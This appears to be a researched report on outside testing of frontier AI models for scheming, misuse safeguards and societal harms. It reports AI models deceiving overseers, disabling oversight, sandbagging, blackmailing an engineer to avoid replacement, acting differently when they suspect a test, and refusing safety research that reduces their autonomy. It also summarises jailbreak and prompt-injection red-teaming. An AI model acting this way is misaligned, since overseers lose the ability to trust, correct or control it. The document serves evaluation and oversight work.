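For OpenAI's models, the versions listed are those the company gave its outside testers as a group. All these releases count as "reported" for scheming.

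### Apollo's tests of o1, o3 and GPT-5

In tests published in December 2024, Apollo gave o1 a strong goal and clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something different. In some runs, o1 tried to disable what appeared to be its own oversight, according to Axios' *AI's spooky "scheming" skill* (2024). Time's *New tests reveal AI capacity for deception* reports that o1 was the only model tested that schemed at least once in every scenario. When Apollo confronted the models, o1 confessed about 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Apollo did not claim that the scenarios were realistic or that models of that generation could cause a catastrophe by scheming.

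o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on the same kind of test, but Apollo also found deception in tasks that resembled ordinary work. In one, a model exceeded a computing limit that it had been told not to change, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and used it anyway.

Apollo also tested whether o3 could sabotage other AI systems and found that it had some ability to do so. The instructions explicitly told the model to commit sabotage, so the result does not show whether it would sabotage them unprompted. Apollo thought scheming by either model was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, but that smaller harms were possible without proper monitoring. For example, a model might mislead a user about a mistake and leave faulty code in place.

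The GPT-5 test was much larger, with 26 evaluations and more than 4,600 samples. In the system card, OpenAI reported that the model took deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. Apollo Research soon revised these rates to 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3 in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, mainly because it had adopted a stricter definition of deception for one coding task. GPT-5's rate on that task fell from 57% to 2.1%.

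GPT-5 still deceived about half as often as o3 after the revision, which changed the absolute rates more than the ratio between them. But that ratio depends on the choice of scenarios. In one test, a model had to report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to close the organisation. With a strongly worded goal, GPT-5 reported false values in 21% of runs and o3 in 1%. With a weaker goal, GPT-5's rate was 3%.

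The helpful-only version of GPT-5 deceived in 28% of runs overall. It probably has similar underlying abilities to the standard version, so most of the gap in deception rates is likely due to a difference in their tendency to deceive. This is some evidence that training GPT-5 to refuse harmful requests also makes it more honest in these tests.

### Apollo's advice against deploying an early Opus 4

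In the best-known outside finding on scheming, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic never released, engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Anthropic hired Apollo to examine the checkpoint and printed Apollo's summary in its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models. The checkpoint sometimes persisted in its deception when questioned, and it deliberately underperformed when it found that a high score would stop its deployment. Apollo did not think the model capable of catastrophic harm, but it wrote that the rates of deception were high enough that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

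Anthropic replied that the findings largely matched its own observations of the checkpoint. It attributed them mostly to a known fault in the model, which readily obeyed harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation. Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset that included such instructions. It restored the dataset and made other changes before release. It also objected that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that artificial details made the absolute level of risk uncertain. Still, it called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning".

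The card has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the final model now behaved roughly in line with other deployed models.

Apollo later ran its tests on the released version and got more mixed results. With a weak goal or none, the model schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint, though still more than every Claude Sonnet model tested. With a strong goal, the rate hadn't changed significantly. Anthropic's changes therefore seem to have made the model less prone to scheme with little prompting, but not under strong instructions. Whether this brought it in line with other models depends on which ones are compared. When Apollo said the early checkpoint had the highest scheming rates it had seen, it added that it had not yet tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

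By then Apollo Research was unsure whether its advice had been too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model, what safeguards the company planned or which AI Safety Level would apply. It also found it hard to predict real behaviour from such simple scenarios. It said it would have been better to recommend investigating the cause and doing more safety training before deployment. Since Anthropic did further training, the two organisations disagreed less than the original wording suggests.

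The LessWrong post *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* raises a more lasting objection: when an audit turns up many obvious problems, nobody has time to look for subtle ones. Apollo's job was to find what Anthropic had missed, but it mostly found the fault that Anthropic already knew about. On self-preservation, at least, Anthropic answers that a model with many subtle schemes would also have produced some moderately subtle ones, and that dozens of hours of human review found only blatant attempts. That is reasonable evidence about the final model, but it comes from Anthropic's staff.

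### How companies and outsiders divided the work

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index found that outside testers ran all the scheming tests for o3. In biology, by contrast, the company usually runs most of the tests. External testing keeps a company from grading its own model's honesty, but readers then depend entirely on what one outside group could see. The o3 card suggests that the model's internal reasoning would help in assessing these risks further. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave Apollo access to the model's reasoning but limited how fast Apollo could run queries. METR separately examined whether GPT-5 could sabotage AI development.

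OpenAI also began measuring deception in-house. An automated monitor read the reasoning behind a large set of conversations representative of real use and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI estimated that 81% of flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive cases, many of which were minor. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than any test Apollo can build, but an outside tester could hardly have done this work because only OpenAI holds them.

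Anthropic did most of its testing of Opus 4 internally. Its alignment assessment covered hidden goals, sandbagging, sabotage and other behaviour, while Apollo's summary takes up about a page. Anthropic found little evidence of systematic deception, but it did find harmful behaviour in extreme settings. In one, the model could avoid being replaced only by blackmailing an engineer, and it tried to in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values.

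Google ran its own tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro for stealth, meaning whether a model can get around oversight, and situational awareness, meaning how much it can work out about its own circumstances. The Future of Life Institute lists autonomous systems, cybersecurity, CBRN and societal risk as the subjects of Google's outside tests, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is classed as "internal only" for scheming. Zhipu told the institute that outsiders had evaluated situational awareness and scheming, but the institute's summary gives no results and names no tester for scheming specifically, so GLM-4.6 is classed as "unnamed" at best.

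METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside the report. The review does not count as an outside test, and neither do METR's other reviews of company reports.

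### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, the companies wanted to identify "model propensities", the kinds of unwanted behaviour that the models might show, so the tests mainly examined how the models tend to behave.

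Anthropic and OpenAI both published findings from their joint alignment tests in August 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

The exchange between the two companies is a borderline case under the counting rule. Each company was an outsider to the other, and few independent groups have as much experience of eliciting a model's worst behaviour. But a rival might gain from making a competitor look bad, or might hold back in the hope of similar treatment. The exchange doesn't count towards any label because the models were already public. This doesn't change the label for Opus 4, o3 and o4-mini, because Apollo's tests already support "reported".

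### One week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Future of Life Institute lists two outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and both examined misalignment. AISI got access on 22 September 2025 and Anthropic released the model on 29 September, so AISI had at most seven days to test it and send Anthropic the results. Anthropic acknowledged that both testers had sent summaries of initial findings "on fairly short notice", and both testers called their findings preliminary or early.

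It is slightly unclear which version the testers used. Anthropic's introduction describes "late pre-deployment snapshots", but bracketed text in their summaries refers to "an early snapshot". Anthropic found no significant differences between these versions and the released model on the behaviour studied.

A week before launch is also late for this domain, because a model that sabotages research could do so as soon as the company's own staff begin to use it. Anthropic had deployed early versions internally throughout the later stages of training. Outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 also finished after broad internal deployment.

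Apollo found strategic deception in 0% of Sonnet 4.5's runs, compared with up to 12% on some tasks for other models. However, Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed when it had clues that a high score would lead to the removal of its knowledge. When the institute placed models in situations where they learned that they would be replaced, Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. The institute warned that only such comparisons between models were meaningful, not the absolute rates. It had built its tests partly on a tool and a scenario from Anthropic, which saved time but made the tests less independent.

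### When a model recognises the test

Both testers found that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it might be in a test. This makes the good results less reassuring, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo found that in at least some cases Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed strong awareness of a test, and could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rate.

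Measured rates of test awareness vary greatly with the method. Apollo found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of its Sonnet 4.5 samples, and the institute found them in 16.6% of the outputs it collected. In Anthropic's automated tests, the model refused or commented on the suspicious setting in about 13% of transcripts. These figures can't be compared, but both outside testers found much higher rates in Sonnet 4.5 than in earlier Claude models. For Opus 4.1, Apollo's rate was 22% and the institute's was 1.6%.

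Anthropic argued that its overall conclusion held despite the model's awareness of being tested. It said the model mostly voiced suspicion in scenarios that a human reader would also find odd, that many subtler tests prompted no such remarks, and that early versions had behaved similarly in real use. Anthropic still called the problem an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

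Apollo's GPT-5 results show how hard it is to establish that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In the system card, deceptive runs contained fewer signs of this awareness than other runs, and OpenAI presented this as evidence that GPT-5 partly adjusted its behaviour when it thought it was being tested. Apollo then repeated the analysis with better graders. It found that some scenarios produced more awareness and others more deception, but that the two were unrelated within most scenarios, and it withdrew the inference. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests, because in 48% of samples the model reasoned about how the task would be graded.

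The British institute tried to make its tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a second AI model to simulate the users and computer systems around a coding assistant at an AI company. To check the simulation, they took real tasks that the institute's staff had given to Anthropic's coding tool, reran them in the simulation, and asked models to tell the real transcripts from the simulated ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

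They then asked four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, to help with safety research that offered opportunities for sabotage. Some tasks would have changed the model being tested, and in some the model worked without a user. They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every flagged case that staff checked was a false alarm. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, especially when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it can end a run before the tester learns what the model would have done.

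| Share of runs in which the model mentioned a possible test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

When asked directly, both models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use by the task itself, Opus 4.5 slightly better. Souly and colleagues argue that this clue may matter less than an unconvincing setting, because a model given the same unusual task in real work would have the same suspicions. Their results are evidence against a widespread tendency to sabotage safety research, but a model that acted only when confident of escaping detection could have passed every test.

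A fall in remarks about testing does not necessarily mean that the problem is shrinking. In 2026 Apollo found fewer such remarks in GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that either the model was less aware of being tested or its awareness had become harder for evaluators to see, according to Forkast. Apollo also found that, at the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than its predecessor did.

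## Safeguards against misuse

Safeguard tests measure whether users can get a model to do something dangerous, while capability tests measure whether the model can do it at all. Capability testers prefer a helpful-only version of the model. Safeguard testers try to get past the product's refusals, filters and account bans, so they need the version customers will get. Few safeguards stop every attacker, so the useful result is how much skill and time an attacker needs to get past them.

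A more capable model does not necessarily have stronger safeguards. UK AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini reports outside results on capability but not on safeguards. It includes Pattern Labs' findings on how well o3 can hack, but no outside results on how hard it would be for a criminal to get o3's help with hacking.

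### The unpublished test of o3's safeguards

The British institute tested an early version of o3's protections before release, but OpenAI's system card does not state how long the test lasted, which harms it covered or whether any attack succeeded. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI's later account of the British institute's work on biological safeguards starts in May 2025, a month after o3's release, so it does not provide the missing details.

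The card's only figures on filtering biological and chemical answers come from OpenAI's own test of a new monitor. The monitor missed four of the 309 unsafe conversations from OpenAI's red-teaming on biological risk, a detection rate of 98.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not simulate attackers who try something new after being blocked.

### Outside attacks on GPT-5

OpenAI built GPT-5's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in layers. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them only in general terms. A filter picks out conversations about biology, and a monitor model then classifies each reply as safe or unsafe to show. OpenAI also bans users who keep making dangerous requests.

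Several outside groups attacked these layers before release. FAR.AI is an AI safety research organisation, and Gray Swan is a security company with an online arena where people compete to break models' safeguards. The figures come from OpenAI's card, except for the British institute's dates and number of reports, which OpenAI published later.

| Outside testers | Effort | Successful attacks | Severity |
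|---|---|---|---|
| 19 contracted biology specialists | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 reported jailbreaks | 3 gave practically useful weapons information, which the monitor would have blocked |
| Gray Swan arena | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports (0.98%) | Of 60 that OpenAI checked, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other 2 were grading errors |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses | One possible route past the monitor, with much worse answers |
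| UK institute | Repeated rounds from May to August | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, some on ChatGPT Agent | One jailbreak got past every layer |
| CAISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Even at Gray Swan's success rate of 0.98%, an attacker who tries many times may well succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.98% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration. It is more reassuring that the system blocked participants about once every four messages, and that the monitor would apparently have stopped nearly everything the model let through.

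OpenAI's case for GPT-5 therefore depends heavily on the monitor, and the British institute tested it hardest. The institute had access to the monitor's reasoning, prototypes of the safeguards, and a helpful-only model. It found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals without making it less capable, but the monitor flagged the resulting content. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card.

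OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would set off many flags and eventually lose their account. This is plausible, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute, so the test doesn't show how soon OpenAI would stop a real attacker.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed faults in the product and in how it enforced its policies, trained some of its classifiers further, and closed gaps that could let harmful content pass without triggering moderation. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. The institute's aims include helping developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, so it was partly judging safeguards it had helped to improve. This is good for security but makes the verdict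 a little less independent.

OpenAI responded less fully to FAR.AI. It said it was acting on some of the weaknesses and would strengthen the system after launch, and it listed the rest as remaining risks.

CAISI's published findings come from a different exercise, in which it red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, after the product's release. It found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. Its full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The exercise tested whether the product protects its users from attackers, not whether it stops users from causing harm.

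### Claude Opus 4 and the bounty programmes

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents the evidence for them. The classifiers were meant to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because Anthropic expected someone trying to build a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

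The largest outside test was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited attackers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions.

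Anthropic also scored how much useful detail the successful attackers obtained. On seven of the eight questions, the answers they obtained scored lower on average than those of a helpful-only model. As Anthropic points out, part of that gap probably arose because attackers moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark.

This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence about Opus 4's safeguards. In the released product, Anthropic used smaller classifiers tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and it warned that they might be less robust. These classifiers also initially covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), whereas the public challenge had been about chemical weapons.

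A bug bounty tested a system closer to the released one. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. It ran the programme with the security company HackerOne and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet behind an updated version of the filters. The bounty closed on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one on Opus 4, with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000.

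Anthropic said the bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had fixes for all of them. It did not say how many people took part in the bounty or how long they spent. In an automated test, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. Like OpenAI's test of the o3 monitor, this test used old attacks and gave attackers no chance to adapt.

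Anthropic expected the safeguards to be imperfect, predicting that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days and that the company could usually respond quickly.

Anthropic disclosed that September, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), that the American and British institutes had also attacked the classifiers before launch. They had access to internal documents, the classifiers' scores, and versions of the system ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. Anthropic did not report success rates, hours spent testing, or which weaknesses the institutes found before Opus 4's release and which they found after.

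Safeguards for Opus 4 are labelled "reported", with a mark showing that the findings appeared outside the card. This label is generous because it rests on a general account of work across several models. Safeguards for GPT-5 are also labelled "reported", based on the model's own card.

### Mostly biological weapons

These tests mainly targeted biological misuse. All ten scoring guides that Gray Swan's participants worked against concerned biological weapons, as did the task of the 19 contracted specialists. OpenAI describes the work of FAR.AI and the government institutes in the card's section on biological and chemical safeguards. The first filter passes only conversations about biology to the monitor, so results that depend on the monitor don't show whether the safeguards would stop hacking.

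OpenAI commissioned some outside red-teaming on other subjects. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tested whether GPT-5 would help plan violence, and in blind comparisons they judged it safer than o3 65% of the time. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in a web page or email to take control of the model. They reported 47 findings. OpenAI considered 10 of them notable and updated its protections before release. Microsoft's red team covered a wider range of harms.

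The emphasis on biology follows from the companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI had classed GPT-5 as "High" only in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic had adopted stricter protections for Opus 4 because of CBRN weapons. The emphasis is also practical. UK AISI notes that a subject with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate users, and security professionals use hacking techniques in their ordinary work.

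Protection was therefore very uneven. For one unnamed model, the institute's experts needed about five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Biological protections had improved quickly. The time needed rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. Even so, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. It did not identify the models, so these results cannot be used to label any release.

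Tests of other safeguards were rarer. The joint government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 used a broader set of harmful requests. Anthropic also developed a safeguard for nuclear risks with the NNSA and says early results show that it works in practice. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of eight developers' models lists an outside tester of safeguards only for GPT-5.

Developers have since extended their safeguards to cover cyberattacks. The 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant has separate sections on biological and cybersecurity safeguards because OpenAI treated the model as "High" in both areas. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic planned to block high-risk security work, including legitimate penetration testing, until it could better restrict access to only people it trusted.

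### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), by four FAR.AI researchers, argues that developers should report dangerous-capability results both before and after adding safeguards. Results without safeguards show what could happen if someone jailbreaks or steals the model, and results with them show whether the protections work, including under attack. If a model looks safe only because it knows little, its results do not show whether the same safeguards would hold for a more capable successor.

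Most companies reported test results either with safeguards or without them, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but none with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards.

Researchers gave four released models chemistry questions harmless enough to avoid refusals, then turned the questions into dangerous requests.

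| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o when testers measure only knowledge, and no different from Gemini 1.5 Pro when they measure only compliance. But o1 has far more knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro and would be more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. The study covers only chemistry, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they call it a proof of concept. FAR.AI has an interest in the recommendation because it also tests safeguards for developers, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

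Bowen and colleagues set a lower minimum in case a developer objects that detailed scores from an unprotected model would help attackers choose a target. Under this minimum, the company discloses only whether the model exceeds a danger threshold that the company set in advance.

The GPT-5 card meets their standard in biology. SecureBio gave long tasks and agent tasks to both a helpful-only version of the model and a version with safeguards. The helpful-only version scored 0.825 on a long virology design task, while the version with safeguards refused every prompt in both groups of tasks. Readers need both results to see how much depends on the safeguards and to avoid assuming that the product would help anyone who asked. The card also reports the results of deliberate attacks, which matter because refusing a direct request shows little about how the model responds to a skilled attacker.

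A helpful-only score is not always an upper limit. On SecureBio's human-pathogen test, where refusals were rare, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the standard version 53.7%. The two versions were from different days in July, so the training that removed the refusals may not be the only cause of the gap.

The card gives only one set of cyberattack scores from Pattern Labs, although OpenAI later said that its outside cyber testers had used models both with and without safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the measured hacking ability an ordinary user could access.

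Even together, both sets of results would not show how useful the model is to someone who has bypassed its safeguards. A jailbreak can make answers worse, so a successful attacker may get much less help than a helpful-only model would provide. Anthropic measured this loss in its chemical weapons challenge. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the possible route FAR.AI found past the monitor caused "substantial output quality degradation", but gave no figure.

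## Persuasion, bias, mental health and other societal harms

Societal harms here are the dangers that developers discuss in their cards but that don't fit under weapons, hacking, autonomy, scheming or safeguards. They have little else in common. For example, a biased answer harms a social group, propaganda harms the public, and a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions harms that user.

Testers also need different methods for each of these harms. One conversation can show that a model will write a racist joke. Bias may appear only when someone compares thousands of answers, measuring persuasion requires an experiment with people, and emotional dependence can take months to develop.

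A single label per release hides more detail here than in other domains, because an outside test of any one harm sets the label for the whole group. The table lists each harm separately, using OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

| Harm | Outside testers | Main outside finding |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Red-teamers (GPT-4, GPT-4o); Microsoft (GPT-5) | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas |
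| Persuasion | Red-teamers (GPT-4o); Microsoft (GPT-5) | A worry that spoken falsehoods persuade more |
| Bias | Red-teamers (GPT-4, GPT-4o) | GPT-4o sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent |
| Hateful, violent and sexual content, including child safety | Red-teamers (GPT-4o); Microsoft (GPT-5) | GPT-5 resisted nearly all attempts |
| Mental health and emotional dependence | Red-teamers (GPT-4o); Microsoft (GPT-5) | GPT-5 could respond better to some users in distress |
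| Privacy | Red-teamers (GPT-4o); Microsoft (GPT-5) | None given separately |
| Economic effects | Economists among the red-teamers (GPT-4) | None given separately |
| Environmental cost; working conditions of data labellers and moderators | None | None |

### The red-teamers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its leading models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It began recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists experts in fields including fairness, disinformation, economics, law, education, healthcare and human-computer interaction, as well as weapons and cybersecurity. The same exercise included a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

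Outside weapons and hacking, the red-teamers' clearest findings were about propaganda. GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, though it was less useful where reliability mattered because it invented facts. It produced plausible plans for setting two factions of a group against each other. In preliminary tests it also wrote text favouring autocratic governments in several languages, and it readily followed subtle hints about the user's views.

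OpenAI did not separate the outside testers' findings on bias from its own. It reported that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes of marginalised groups. The testing focused on how the model portrays people, and much less on what might happen if an employer used it to choose between job applicants.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters to predict how the launch would affect competition between AI developers. They expected a further six-month delay and a quieter publicity campaign to each reduce the pressure to race. Few outside assessments have covered whether releasing a model would make the industry less careful, though this one did not test the model itself.

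OpenAI's 100 or more red-teamers for GPT-4o spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries, a much wider group than the mostly Western experts who had tested GPT-4. They listed 26 fields of expertise, including psychology, persuasion, child safety, political use and anthropology. Ten people started on an early checkpoint in March 2024, and by the last of four phases 65 were using near-final versions in the iPhone app. OpenAI released the text version in May, partway through the testing, but the red-teaming concentrated on speech, which OpenAI released later.

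The red-teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to invent conspiracy theories. Some feared that these claims would be more convincing in an emotional voice. During early testing, which included trials by OpenAI's own staff, people spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI used the red-teamers' conversations to build repeatable tests, which it then ran itself.

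OpenAI also measured persuasion itself. GPT-4o's articles and text chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. In a survey of more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later.

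Based on the text results, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories of its safety framework: cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and autonomy. No outside party measured persuasion, the category with the highest risk rating, although some of the red-teamers specialized in it.

Outside researchers also helped build tests in five African languages. On school science questions in Hausa, accuracy rose from 26.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75.4% for GPT-4o, compared with 94.8% in English. (The card's text mistakenly gives the Amharic figures for Hausa.) The researchers translated or wrote the questions, but it is unclear who ran the tests, so this work alone can't justify a label.

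GPT-4 and GPT-4o count as "reported" for societal harms because OpenAI names its red-teamers and gives some of their findings. The label is generous, since the GPT-4o card lists the red-teamers' names separately from their fields and readers can't tell who tested the model for what.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-5

By 2025 OpenAI was using many more outside testers but listed narrower priorities. More than 400 people spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5, or about 12 hours each, close to Zach Stein-Perlman's estimate of 10 hours for a typical red-teamer. The priorities included jailbreaks, prompt injection, biological weapons and the planning of violent attacks, but not bias, persuasion or mental health. OpenAI ran the bias benchmark itself, along with its tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

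Microsoft's AI Red Team covered much more. Over several weeks, more than 70 of Microsoft's security and safety specialists attacked successive checkpoints of GPT-5's reasoning model by hand. They also used an automated tool to run almost a million hostile conversations. Their work covered 18 kinds of harm in three groups:

- "frontier harms", such as weapons, malware and persuasion
- content safety, including child safety, misinformation, harassment and leaks of private information
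- psychosocial harms, including emotional dependence, harmful advice and poor responses in a crisis

Microsoft judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in the first two groups. Attempts to get explicit hate speech, graphic violence or sexual content involving children almost always failed. In the third group, Microsoft found that the model could do better at recognising and responding to some users in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI said this matched its own findings on earlier models. Its summary includes no failure rates, so readers can't tell how often the model mishandled a crisis.

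CyberScoop contrasted Microsoft's public praise for GPT-5's "safety profiles" with an outside firm's scan of the model after release, which the firm called "terrible". The two companies may have tested quite different things, but nobody can check this without Microsoft's figures.

Microsoft counts as an outside tester because OpenAI does not employ Microsoft's staff, although it is a major investor in OpenAI and supplies computing power for training OpenAI's models. GPT-5 is labeled "reported" for societal harms because of Microsoft's testing. Without that testing, GPT-5 would be labeled "internal only", unless the red-teaming on violent attacks were counted under societal harms instead of safeguards.

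### Advice from clinicians

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was also asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers to comment on its definitions of worrying conversations and its methods for testing them. This is advice, so it does not count as an outside test.

Clinicians had a larger role in the update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work by more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal answers, and some rated the safety of answers the models gave. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the updated model and earlier models.

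| Subject | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o (clinicians) | August GPT-5 (automated score) | October GPT-5 (automated score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores show the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the 27% figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, so only OpenAI's own graders measured the improvement since August. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings, which limits how precise any score in this area can be.

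The October scores cover the faster default model, not the reasoning model that Microsoft tested, so they do not measure the weakness Microsoft reported. They do suggest that the default model, which most people used in August, had a similar and probably serious problem. No outside tester had published a figure for that problem.

This work would count as internal testing with outside graders, like Deloitte's grading of Anthropic's weapons trial, because OpenAI chose the conversations and designed the comparison. Rating a model's answers is still closer to testing than to advice. The work also came too late to affect GPT-5's label.

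The clinicians continued to influence OpenAI through its internal tests. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI included mental health and emotional reliance in its standard pre-release checks. Mental health specialists also advised OpenAI on how long ChatGPT should take earlier signs of danger into account. Their input probably improves the tests, but OpenAI still runs them and reports the scores.

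### Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6

Anthropic's own Safeguards team tested Claude Opus 4 for harmful content, child safety, political bias and discrimination. The model gave harmless answers to 98.43% of plainly harmful requests, on subjects from influence operations to suicide. Anthropic also hires crowd workers for adversarial testing, but the system card does not link them to tests of any particular societal harm. Opus 4 therefore counts as "internal only" in this domain.

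The same card has a section on an external evaluation of model welfare, which concerns possible harm to the model itself. The evaluator was very probably Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. In 2026 Eleos interviewed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found it much less suggestible than Opus 4 on these subjects, according to the summary page *Eleos AI Research*.

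Suggestibility is a serious problem for this method. If a model's account of its feelings changes with the wording of the question, the account is poor evidence that the model has feelings. Welfare also doesn't belong in any of the six domains. Counting it as a societal harm would raise Opus 4's label without any outsider having tested the model for bias, manipulation or harm to users.

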